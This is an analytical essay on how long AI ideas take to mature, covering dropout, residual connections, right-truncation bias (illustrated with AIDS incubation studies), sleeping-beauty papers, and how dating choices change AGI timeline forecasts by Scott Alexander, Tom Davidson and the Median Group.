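Lists of AI lags leave out many successes as well as failures, and the missing successes tend to be the fast ones. A method that became important after lying unused for thirty years makes a better story than one that other researchers adopted within a year, so people rarely think of the faster method as having a lag.

Dropout, for example, had a lag of three months. Neural networks can memorise their training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Dropout reduces this by switching off a random selection of units at each training step, so that no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. Geoffrey Hinton and four colleagues posted a paper on it in July 2012, and in October a network that used dropout won the ImageNet competition. The 26- and 42-year lags for backpropagation are measured to the same win. Hinton built the winning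 network with two of those colleagues, which partly explains the short lag.

Residual connections spread almost as fast. A layer with a residual connection adds its input to its output, so it only has to learn what to change. The addition also gives the rates of change computed in backpropagation a direct route back through the network, which makes networks with many layers easier to train. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft published the method in December 2015, after using it to win that year's ImageNet competition with a 152-layer network. By September 2016, nine months after publication, Google was using a network with residual connections for all Chinese-to-English translations on its website and in its app.

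The Adam optimiser, published in December 2014, adjusts the size of each weight's training steps according to that weight's recent gradients. Researchers were using it to train image-captioning networks by February 2015, and the transformer's inventors used it in 2017.

Wissner-Gross's six algorithm lags average 18 years. Adding dropout, with a lag of 0 years, and residual connections, with a lag of 1 year, lowers the mean to just under 14. He gives a 25-year lag for GoogLeNet, the 2014 image classifier, but it would be only two years if measured from dropout, which GoogLeNet also used. Most AI systems combine old and new ideas, so the recorded lag depends on which idea we treat as the main one.

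A defender of long lags has two good replies. The first is that these ideas are refinements, and transformative AI may need something on the scale of backpropagation. This is plausible, although residual connections were important enough that the transformer's designers put them around every attention step. The second is that an idea often looks quick because we date it from the version people used. Jürgen Schmidhuber traces residual connections to a 1991 thesis by his student Sepp Hochreiter, and counting from that thesis to Google's translation system gives a lag of 25 years instead of nine months.

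Some ideas also catch on quickly and then disappear. The 2012 ImageNet winner included a step called local response normalisation, which reduced a unit's output when related units were strongly active. Two years later a team at Oxford found that it did not improve their networks, and it soon fell out of use. It reached a winning system about as quickly as dropout did, but it seldom appears in accounts of what made deep learning work.

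### Too long or too short?

Missing cases can make the estimated lag too long or too short. Failures don't belong in an estimate of how long successful ideas take, so ordinary survivorship bias isn't the problem. Leaving out fast successes such as dropout and Adam makes the average too long, as does including treatments like vitamin E that only seemed to work. Leaving out recent ideas that will succeed but haven't yet makes it too short. Nobody has counted the missing AI ideas of either kind, so we can't say which error is larger.

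Forecasts usually ask whether an idea will work by a certain date, and then the failures matter. Imagine a writer who has read mostly about slow successes and concludes that a quarter of ideas mature within 20 years. In the formula, the writer has assumed that p is 1 and F(20) is 0.25. Three possible realities show what could be wrong with this:

| Share that ever mature (p) | Share of successes within 20 years (F) | True chance by year 20 | The writer's 25% is |
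|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% | too high |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | right |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 48% | too low |

In all three cases, the writer has overestimated how many ideas succeed and underestimated how quickly the successful ones work out. The errors can cancel out, or either one can outweigh the other.

If AI ideas succeeded as rarely as the medical findings of 1979 to 1983, with p between 5% and 10%, the writer's 25% would be too high no matter how fast the successes were. But a medical idea has to pass years of trials, while a researcher can try a new training method in a few days and use it if it helps. Many AI ideas probably fail too, and most of the failures may never be published because the attempts take so little time.

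## Do newer AI ideas mature faster, or does it only look that way?

Going by a few famous examples, lags in AI are shrinking fast. Backpropagation took 26 years from the *Nature* paper of 1986 to the ImageNet result of 2012. The transformer took five years from its 2017 paper to ChatGPT, or eight if we start from the 2014 work on attention. In January 2022 researchers at Google reported that language models solve more problems with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples with every intermediate step. A little over two and a half years later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason in steps without such examples.

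Geoffrey Hinton's capsules date from 2017, like the transformer, but are still not in wide use, so they have no lag to average. If they came into use in 2040, their lag would be 23 years, and the average for the two ideas would rise from the transformer's 5 years to 14.

A count made in 2026 can include lags of up to 56 years for ideas from 1970, but only up to nine years for ideas from 2017. Statisticians call this problem right truncation. The sample leaves out every idea whose lag had not ended by the time of the count, so more of the long lags are missing for newer ideas.

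### Constant lags that seem to shrink

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that nothing about AI research has ever changed. Lags always follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years. This means that an idea still pending has the same chance of maturing in the next year, about 3.3%, however old it is. Assume too that every idea matures eventually. (Ideas that never mature would not affect the averages below.)

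Now take a cohort of age c and call the share that has matured F. An idea still pending at age c will take another 30 years on average, for a total lag of c + 30. The average over the whole cohort has to be 30, so if M is the mean lag of the matured ideas:

F × M + (1 − F) × (c + 30) = 30

With an exponential distribution, F is 1 − e^(−c/30), and solving for M gives:

M = 30 − c / (e^(c/30) − 1)

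| Year of origin | Age in 2026 | Share matured | Mean lag of matured ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 56 | 85% | 19.8 years |
| 1986 | 40 | 74% | 15.7 years |
| 2017 | 9 | 26% | 4.3 years |

A historian who calculated these averages in 2026 would find that lags appeared to have fallen by almost four-fifths since 1970, although the true mean had stayed at 30 years. Even the 1970 average would be a third below the true mean. The transformer's five-year lag would be ordinary among ideas of its age that had already matured.

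Grouping ideas by the year they matured can still make lags look too short. An idea that matured in 2022 could have come from any earlier year, but the number of people proposing ideas has grown, so most of the ideas available to mature are young. If the number of new ideas grows at a steady rate g, the mean lag of those maturing in a given year is 1 / (1/30 + g). That is 30 years with no growth, 12 years with growth of 5% a year, and 7.5 years with growth of 10%. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, grew by more than 20% a year between 2014 and 2025. Papers are not the same as ideas, but a field growing anywhere near that fast would seem to have short lags even if each idea took as long to mature as before.

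Lags can also appear to lengthen even if ideas are not maturing more slowly. In Alexander Wissner-Gross's table of six breakthroughs, the lag from algorithm to breakthrough rises from 10 years for the 1994 breakthrough to 23 for the 2015 one. He dated all six algorithms to between 1983 and 1992, so the later breakthroughs almost had to have longer lags.

### How epidemiologists handled AIDS

Researchers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they were trying to find out how long after HIV infection people developed AIDS. For most patients, nobody knew the date of infection. Patients infected by a blood transfusion were an exception, so researchers started with those who had developed AIDS and looked up when they had received the blood. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) describes the general case, in which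 people enter a study when the second of two events happens and researchers then work out when the first one happened. Lags collected this way are right truncated. Historians collect lags in the same way when they start from a working technology and look for its origin.

The best-known data covered 258 adults and 37 children who had developed AIDS by 30 June 1986. The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for such data, points out that anyone infected from January 1983 onwards could be in the sample only if they became ill within three and a half years.

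Most people take much longer to become ill. *Twenty-seven year surveillance of blood transfusion recipients infected with HIV-1* followed 212 people in China who had no antiviral treatment before they became ill. By the end, 191 had become ill, after an average of 115 months (range 13 to 263). This average is slightly too low because it leaves out the 21 people who were still well. But the researchers knew how many infected people were still well, which the American researchers of 1986 did not.

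Stephen Lagakos and two colleagues published a correction in 1988. It compares cases only where a longer lag would have been visible. Suppose a researcher finds 120 patients, half of them infected eight years before the count and half four years before:

| Infected | Ill within 4 years | Ill after 4 to 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years before the count | 30 | 30 |
| 4 years before the count | 60 | Not yet visible |

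In the raw data, 90 of the 120 patients, or 75%, became ill within four years. But only those infected eight years earlier could have taken longer, and half of them did. If the more recent group, with 60 patients so far, is like them, about 60 more people in it will become ill over the next four years. The corrected share is therefore 90 out of 180, or 50%.

The correction has two limits that matter for AI. The 50% is a share of the people who become ill within eight years, not of everyone infected. The data include only people who became ill within that time, so they can't show how many people take longer. In their 1989 analysis of the transfusion cases, Kalbfleisch and Lawless concluded that this makes it hard to estimate the number of people infected or percentiles of the incubation time, such as the median. In 1986, Kung-Jong Lui and colleagues had estimated a mean incubation time of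 4.5 years by assuming a particular shape for the distribution, but their 90% confidence interval ran from 2.6 to 14.2 years.

The vignette tries different assumptions about the missing cases. It compares how quickly patients aged 59 or under developed AIDS with how quickly older patients did. The younger group's rate is 3.2 times the older group's if nobody takes longer than three and a half years, and 7.7 times if 55% of the older patients do. The vignette adds that the data can't show which assumption is right.

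The correction is also limited because it assumes that people infected recently will take as long to fall ill as people infected earlier. That is reasonable for a virus with no treatment. In AI, we want to find out whether recent ideas take as long as earlier ones, so we can't correct a list of lags by assuming they do and then use it to show whether lags have changed. Statistical tests can check the assumption, but only over the range of lags that the data cover.

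### Earlier claims of shrinking lags

Lags appeared to be shrinking long before modern AI. In a 1966 report to a US government commission, Frank Lynn examined twenty major innovations. The average time from basic discovery to commercial use fell from 37 years for 1885–1919 to 24 years for 1920–1944 and 14 years for 1945–1964.

Lynn presumably grouped the innovations by when they reached the market, because an average lag of 14 years is hard to fit into a period of discovery that had ended only two years before 1966. If he had grouped them by discovery date, his result would be a clear case of right truncation, since no discovery made after 1945 could have had a lag of 37 years by 1966. With grouping by market date, growth in the number of discoveries is the more likely problem. In the simple model above, if true lags always averaged 37 years and the number of new discoveries went from no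 growth to growth of 4.4% a year, the measured average would eventually fall to 14. Lynn's sample also included only innovations that already looked major in the mid-1960s, which would favour recent ones that had developed quickly. The decline may be partly real, but twenty innovations in three groups are weak evidence for it.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn had far more data for their 2010 paper *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that they adopted newer technologies faster.

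Their result is harder to dismiss because the countries existed whether or not they adopted anything. They form something like a cohort, and the data show which of them lack a technology. The data ended in 2003, so a technology invented in the early 1980s could show a lag of at most about twenty years. But by 2003 nearly every country had at least some mobile phones and internet access, so few long lags can have been missing, and the trend is probably real.

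But it is a trend in how quickly successful inventions spread between countries, which is closer to Rodney Brooks's deployment stage than to the lag of an AI idea. For most of its lag, backpropagation did not yet work well, and faster shipping and better telephone lines would not have helped much with that. All 15 technologies also spread around the world, so the paper has no evidence on whether new inventions are more likely to succeed than old ones were.

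### Reasons to expect a real speed-up

Right truncation would make lags seem to shrink even if they were constant, but there are good reasons to think AI ideas do now mature faster.

One explanation is that researchers no longer have to wait as long for the other things a new idea needs. The people who demonstrated backpropagation in 1986 had to wait for faster computers, large collections of labelled images and companies willing to pay for both. The transformer was developed at Google, which already had specialised chips, a translation product and billions of pages of text. If this explanation is right, lags should be short only for ideas that can use existing chips and data. An idea that needed a different kind of chip, or data that nobody collects, could still take decades.

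Another reason is that AI companies' growing revenue pays for more computing power, which lets researchers test more ideas. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. More researchers can also test more ideas, but an increase in their number also makes lags look shorter, through the growth effect described above.

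AI now helps with the research too. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

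The main public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster is AECI, its version of an index that combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

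Outsiders disagree about what the figures imply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Some progress comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes computing power for testing as well as researchers' work. After accounting for both, Cotra concludes that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment.

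Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour, but doubling both labour and compute has the same effect. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls to less than half when the extra computing power is counted.

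Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the rate did change. He notes that the public models alone are consistent with an unchanged pace apart from one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out.

### Why METR's figure is not a lag

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR measured how fast a test score rises each year, which doesn't establish that AI ideas now take half as long to mature. The measure doesn't include when any idea originated or matured, and it combines the effects of old ideas, new ideas and larger training runs. The score could rise twice as fast because Anthropic was getting more out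 of the transformer, without any new idea maturing sooner.

AI's help with research does not explain the famous short lags either. The transformer's lag ended in 2022 and chain-of-thought prompting's in 2024, both before the acceleration METR measured. AI's help since October 2025 can only affect ideas that had not yet become working technology by then.

If the doubling lasts, it could shorten those lags. An idea from 2017 that needed 30 years of work at the old pace would have had about eight by late 2025. The other 22 would take 11 years at double speed, so the idea would mature in about 2036, after 19 years instead of 30. An idea first proposed in late 2025 would take 15 years. But these estimates assume that the whole lag consists of work that AI speeds up. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, and much of backpropagation's lag passed while hardly anyone was working on it.

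### Comparing cohorts at the same age

A fair test of whether ideas mature faster compares the share of each cohort that matured within the same number of years. Ideas from 2017 have had nine years as of 2026, so we would compare the share of them that have matured with the share of 1970 ideas that had matured by 1979 and the share of 1986 ideas that had matured by 1995. An idea that took longer counts as not yet matured, even if it later became famous. If we say backpropagation matured when it was used to read cheques in 1996, it would count as not yet matured whether we date the idea to 1970 or 1986, since it missed even the later limit by a year.

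With a constant mean lag of 30 years, 26% of each cohort would mature within nine years, and the apparent trend would vanish. If lags had really changed, the share would show it, while the average lag of the matured ideas would hardly move:

| True mean lag | Mean lag of ideas matured within nine years | Share matured within nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 4.4 years | 14% |
| 30 years | 4.3 years | 26% |
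| 15 years | 4.1 years | 45% |

Ideas that matured within nine years took four or five years on average in all three cases. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the transformer's five-year lag about whether AI ideas now mature faster. To judge that, we would need to know how many other ideas from 2017 had matured by 2026.

The test also has to include ideas from earlier decades that matured quickly. In 1988 Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, a method in which a program improves its predictions by comparing each one with the next. By 1992 Gerald Tesauro at IBM had used it to build a program that played backgammon nearly as well as the best human players. In 1995 Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into one accurate classifier. Six years later Paul Viola and Michael Jones used it to find faces in images in real time.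 If we date maturity from these systems, the lags are four and six years, about the same as the transformer's.

Twenty ideas in each cohort would be too few to settle the question, because a doubling of speed would raise the expected number of early successes from about five to nine, a difference that could easily arise by chance. About a hundred ideas per cohort would usually be enough to detect a doubling. The acceleration that METR measured cannot be tested this way until 2034, when ideas first proposed in late 2025 will be nine years old.

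## How do these choices change forecasts of transformative AI?

Nobody has counted how many AI ideas from each period have matured, so forecasters have to rely on the dates of famous breakthroughs. In May 2026 Scott Alexander used such dates on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to argue that people who think LLMs can never become AGI should still take seriously the chance of AGI within a few years.

### Counting from the last breakthrough

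Alexander used Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will, at the median, last as long again. In his calculation, the thing that has lasted is the wait for a new breakthrough. If the last one came e years ago, the chance of another within t years is:

t / (t + e)

One way to justify the formula is to assume that today is equally likely to fall anywhere between the last breakthrough and the next. Then there is a 50% chance that at least half of the wait is over, leaving at most e years, and a 25% chance that at least three-quarters of it is over, leaving at most e/3 years.

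Alexander estimated the wait for breakthroughs of two sizes, because sceptics disagree about how much of current AI would have to change. Yann LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. For an advance as big as the transformer, Alexander counted from 2017 and got a median wait of 9 years, with a 25% chance of a wait of 3 years or less. For one as big as deep learning, he counted from 2010 and got a median of 16 years, with a 25% chance of about 5 years or less. He pointed out that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

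Both dates have rivals, and the forecast changes with them:

| Counting from | Years to 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: ChatGPT | 4 | 1 year | 4 years | 12 years |
| 2017: the transformer (Alexander) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 2014: attention | 12 | 4 years | 12 years | 36 years |
| 2010: modern deep learning (Alexander) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
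| 1986: the *Nature* paper on backpropagation | 40 | 13 years | 40 years | 120 years |
| 1970: Linnainmaa's thesis | 56 | 19 years | 56 years | 168 years |

The chance of a breakthrough within five years is 36% counting from the transformer paper and 8% counting from Linnainmaa's thesis. An 8% chance is still too high to ignore, but it is much less alarming than Alexander's figures.

His two dates also follow different rules. He dates the transformer from the paper that introduced it in 2017, but he dates deep learning from 2010, roughly when an idea at least 24 years old began to work well. If we date both from when they worked, using ChatGPT for the transformer and the 2012 ImageNet result for deep learning, the medians are 4 and 14 years. If we date both from when someone first published the idea, the medians are 9 years for the transformer and 40 or 56 for deep learning. The first pair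 are forecasts of when the next big idea will start to work, and the second are forecasts of when someone will publish it.

We also may not know when the last breakthrough happened. In 2018, when hardly anyone took language models seriously, a forecaster using this method would probably have counted from 2010 and given 2026 as the median year for the next breakthrough, even though the transformer was already a year old. Similarly, if someone published the transformer's successor in 2024, the wait that Alexander was estimating is already over. The count would restart from 2024, and the median wait for the breakthrough after that would be two years.

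The formula also predicts only that some breakthrough of a given size will happen, and it might not be the one AGI needs. The sceptics themselves think the transformer was a breakthrough of that size and wasn't enough for AGI. If the next one has an even chance of being enough, Alexander's 25% falls to 12.5%.

### Would a new idea catch on quickly?

Alexander considered the objection that a new technology takes time to mature after it is invented. He accepted that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but argued that companies spent most of that time scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". In his view, if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

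The reply matters because his forecast waits are so short that a lag of a few years would delay them considerably. The chance of an advance like the transformer reaches 25% in 2029 if labs can use the idea at once, but not until 2034 if the idea takes another five years to become usable. His view is supported by dropout and residual connections, which spread within months, though both could use existing chips and data.

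Labs would also have to be willing to bet on the new idea. Alexander says labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. He doesn't think this will cause a delay, because if LLMs keep improving until they reach AGI, nobody needs the new idea, and if LLMs stall, labs will switch. But many sceptics expect something in between. LLMs might keep getting better at profitable work for years without gaining the ability they lack, and labs would have little reason to switch during that time.

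If LLMs do stall, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while labs try out the proposals for new paradigms that they "already have lying around". This fits badly with his use of Lindy's law to forecast when the next paradigm will be invented, because if one of those proposals is the right one, someone has already invented it.

### The missing idea may already be in print

The same difficulty affects arguments for long timelines. A forecast that adds a past lag to the origin date of a missing idea should use the same dating rule for both. Suppose we take backpropagation's lag, up to the ImageNet result of 2012, as typical:

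| Dating rule for backpropagation | Lag | Dating rule for the missing idea | Its origin date | It matures in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement (1970) | 42 years | First statement | 1990, for example | 2032 |
| First persuasive demonstration (1986) | 26 years | First persuasive demonstration | 2027 at the earliest | 2053 |
| First statement (1970) | 42 years | First persuasive demonstration | 2027 at the earliest | 2069 |

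The third row is inconsistent, unlike the first two. It includes the sixteen years when backpropagation existed but neural network researchers had not yet accepted it, then assumes that the missing idea has not yet begun an equivalent period. Yarrow Bouchard came close to this by dating backpropagation from 1970 but measuring the lag for a successor to LLMs from when someone finds the right one. By the 1970 standard, someone may have found it long ago without anybody noticing.

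The year 1990 in the first row is only an example. If a missing idea takes 42 years to become working technology and is equally likely to have appeared at any time in the past 42, it will take another 21 years on average. So if a forecast gets a long lag by dating ideas from their first statement, much of that lag may already have passed. The idea may also not have appeared yet, in which case the full 42 years are still to come.

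Alexander Wissner-Gross took long lags as a reason for optimism. In his essay for Edge, he suggested that the key algorithms for AI breakthroughs are often "latent": already in the literature, but not yet trained on a large, high-quality dataset or adapted to current hardware. He thought creating the right datasets might speed up breakthroughs by a factor of ten. Brooks uses lags of similar length to argue that new technology will arrive slowly.

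In all six of Wissner-Gross's cases, the algorithm was at least ten years old when the breakthrough came. If that pattern continued, every comparable breakthrough before 2036 would use an algorithm published by 2026. But the pattern depends on dating each algorithm from an ancestor of the version that succeeded.

His 2016 essay also predicted that, given the right training data, we might already have the algorithms and hardware for machines to write long creative works, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years. LLMs have since learned to write at length and pass difficult exams, but they use the transformer, which appeared the year after his essay. He was right that the algorithm behind them already existed if we take it to be backpropagation or attention, but wrong if we take it to be the transformer. Either way, the enormous text collections were only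 one of the things that had been missing.

### Papers that slept for decades

Researchers who study citations have looked for other ideas that, like Linnainmaa's, went unnoticed. They call a paper a sleeping beauty if it attracts little attention for years and then suddenly becomes popular. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) searched for them among 22 million papers from 1900 to 2011.

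Each paper's score is based on its citations per year. The method draws a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year, it divides the paper's shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then adds up the results. If a paper has no citations for ten years and then gets 20 in its best year, the line rises by 2 a year, and the gaps of 0, 2, 4, up to 18 add up to a score of 90. If the wait is fifty years instead, the score is 490. A paper scores zero if its citations rise by the same amount each year until they peak.

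The fifteen highest-scoring papers went between 46 and 101 years before their citations took off, with a median of 67. One was a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on principal component analysis, which summarises data with many variables using only a few. Its citations took off in 2002. Another, a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, became popular in 2007.

These periods are longer than nearly every lag in the history of AI, but some of them are misleading. Harold Hotelling developed principal component analysis independently in 1933, and statisticians used it for decades while seldom citing Pearson. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics, which also made the top fifteen, is classed as dormant until 1994, although physicists had argued about it since it appeared. People can use or debate an idea without citing the paper that introduced it, so a late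 surge in citations is poor evidence of when they began to use the idea.

Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, because the scores run continuously from low to high with no gap separating them from ordinary papers. But only 1% of the papers scored above 33, and a score of 318 was enough to reach the top 1,000 out of 22 million. Most papers' citations peak soon after publication and then decline. The 22 million exclude almost 13 million papers in the same database that had no citations. Some of those may still become sleeping beauties, but the study can't show how many.

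How long a paper has already gone unnoticed also matters. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) recounts an earlier finding that, for papers with almost no citations, the chance of later attracting many citations falls rapidly as the period of neglect gets longer. So decades of neglect don't mean that an idea is closer to success. An unnoticed paper from 2016 would probably have a better chance of being taken up soon than one from 1986.

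For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Backpropagation is similar, in that Linnainmaa's method became important outside the field where he developed it. This makes it less surprising that an AI researcher might overlook a useful paper, and harder to guess where to look for one.

Data can also go unused for years. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary described the friendships in a karate club that had split in two. Hardly anyone noticed the paper for about 30 years, until network researchers began using the club to test programs that find groups within a network. Here the data existed long before the algorithms, the reverse of the pattern in Wissner-Gross's table.

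The strongest evidence that neglected papers can contain useful technology comes from patents. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (van Raan, 2016) reports that about half of all sleeping beauties deal with applications, and that patents cite sleeping beauties significantly more often than normal papers. Because a paper counts as a sleeping beauty only after its neglect has ended, this tells us little about papers that are still neglected. One of those may contain the idea needed for AGI, but the citation studies give no way to identify it or predict when it will be noticed.

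### One idea or ten?

A low success rate is less discouraging when many ideas are available. If ten independent ideas each have a 10% chance of working within twenty years, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If each has only a 5% chance, about the rate at which promising medical findings became licensed treatments, the chance that at least one works is still 40%.

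Ideas in the same field are rarely independent, though. Every method of training deep networks suffered when computers were too slow, and reviewers who distrusted neural networks around 2000 were unlikely to distrust only one kind. If labs refuse to try new paradigms while LLMs are profitable, they will probably neglect all ten ideas at once. A shared obstacle like these can greatly reduce the chance of any success, even if the chance for each idea stays at 10%:

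| Assumption | Chance for each idea | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| The ten ideas are independent | 10% | 65% |
| There is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle stops them all; otherwise each has a 20% chance | 10% | 45% |
| There is an 80% chance that a shared obstacle stops them all; otherwise each has a 50% chance | 10% | 20% |
| They all succeed or all fail | 10% | 10% |

A historian's list of past successes and failures might give a good estimate of the 10%, but deciding which row applies would take separate evidence, such as whether ideas tend to fail and recover together. Ideas about neural networks did, which suggests that 65% is too high.

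AGI might also need more than one new idea. If it needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 65% chance, the chance of getting both is 42%. If it needs six, one for each problem on Bouchard's list, the chance of getting them all is 8%. But the six problems may not be independent. A system that learned continually might also become more reliable and need fewer examples, so a single idea could solve several of the problems.

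### Davidson's start date

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) built a forecast that doesn't depend on dating particular ideas. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and since then had learned only how much work and computing power went into AI each year, and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then asked what that person should expect. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

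Each year counts as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first attempt, the forecaster chooses a starting estimate of that chance, and each failure lowers it. Davidson's central starting estimate was 1 in 300. After 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2020, it falls to 1 in 364. In his main version of the model, the chance of success within the next t years is:

t / (t + e + m)

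Here e is the number of years people have been trying, and m is the median number of years the forecaster expected it to take at the outset. A starting estimate of 1 in 300 makes m 299. With e at 64, the probability for the sixteen years from 2020 to 2036 is 16 / (16 + 64 + 299), or 4.2%.

Lindy's law is the same formula with m set to zero. Its only evidence is the number of years since the start, so redating a breakthrough changes Alexander's forecast a lot. Davidson adds those years to 299 other years, so moving the start by a few decades hardly changes his forecast.

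Davidson tested several start dates. People could afford computing power comparable to the brain's from about 2000, and the first digital computer dates from 1945. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. The earliest date, 5000 BC, is for the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since society began. These are the chances of AGI by 2036:

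| Starting estimate | 5000 BC | 1650 | 1945 | 1956 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.23% | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.22% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The 5000 BC column is misleading because it gives a year in the Bronze Age as much weight as 2019. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years. With these weights and a starting estimate of 1 in 300, the chance by 2036 was around 3%.

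The starting estimate matters more than the start date, and it can also be biased by counting only successes. One of Davidson's sources was a list of eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Setting m to 75 would give a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson recognised that a list of successful fields has a selection bias and tried to correct for it. His conservative estimate was a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to setting m to 300 and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 4%. The correction is reasonable, but its size was a judgement call because he had no list of the fields that failed.

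Davidson's model counts every year without AGI the same way, whether it was a year in which researchers abandoned perceptrons, companies dropped expert systems, or ImageNet or the transformer appeared. He therefore doesn't have to decide which ideas were dead ends, but the model also doesn't use any information specific to those failures. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against it arriving soon, and that a forecast as low as 1% has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI is extremely hard to build.

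Davidson also tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. With two achievements, the chance of success by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%. Requiring two makes early success less likely, and because he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, later success became more likely. The model also assumed only that at least one achievement was missing, so a sceptic who is sure that several are missing would get a lower figure.

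Davidson criticised the kind of reasoning Alexander later used. If a new building has stood for a month, it would be silly to expect it to be knocked down in another month, because buildings usually last for years. He argued that Lindy-style estimates are usually too short for this reason, unless the thing has already lasted much longer than expected. If we thought in 2017 that a successor to the transformer would take a median of 20 years, then after nine years without one, the median remaining wait is 29 years instead of the 9 that Lindy's law gives. If we make the same assumption but count from 1970, the median is 76 years instead of 56. The choice of date still matters, but the longest wait is now less than three times the shortest, compared with about six times under Lindy's law.

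Alexander, on the other hand, calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on the wait, because AI has far more researchers than before and will increasingly have help from AI itself. Davidson's results give this some support. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted attempts by growth in research effort instead of by years, and to 15% when he counted them by growth in computing power. The two corrections work in opposite directions, and which is larger depends on how long we expected the successor to take. We would have to base that expectation on past gaps between breakthroughs, which have the dating problems shown in the first table.

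Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out everything AI systems could do, so the model can't account for progress since 2021. He intended it as a starting point that other evidence could be added to.

### The Median Group's list of insights

The Median Group made more direct use of dated ideas in 2018, when it compiled a list of the insights behind current AI. *More Insight Timelines* notes that the list goes back to China's Han dynasty. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, describes the resulting model in a review of forecasts. The Median Group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 neural network design for processing sequences, and fitted a straight line to the growth in their number since 1945. The user guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model extends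 the line to estimate when they will find the rest.

Instead of one fraction, the user can choose a Pareto distribution, which gives some probability to totals far larger than the number found so far. In the simplest case, if people have found K insights and are finding r more each year, the chance of finding the rest within t years is:

t / (t + K/r)

This has the same form as Lindy's law, with K/r in place of the time since the last breakthrough. With 80 insights so far and one more each year, K/r is 80, and the chance of finishing within 25 years is 24%.

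Changing a single date barely affects the forecast. Moving backpropagation from 1986 to 1970, for example, shifts one point on the line and leaves K the same. Splitting every insight into two smaller ones makes no difference, because K and r both double. Adding 20 insights from before 1945 would raise K without affecting r, lowering the chance of transformative AI within 25 years from 24% to 20%. Leaving out recent insights that nobody has recognised yet makes the forecast too late, because they affect r more than K.

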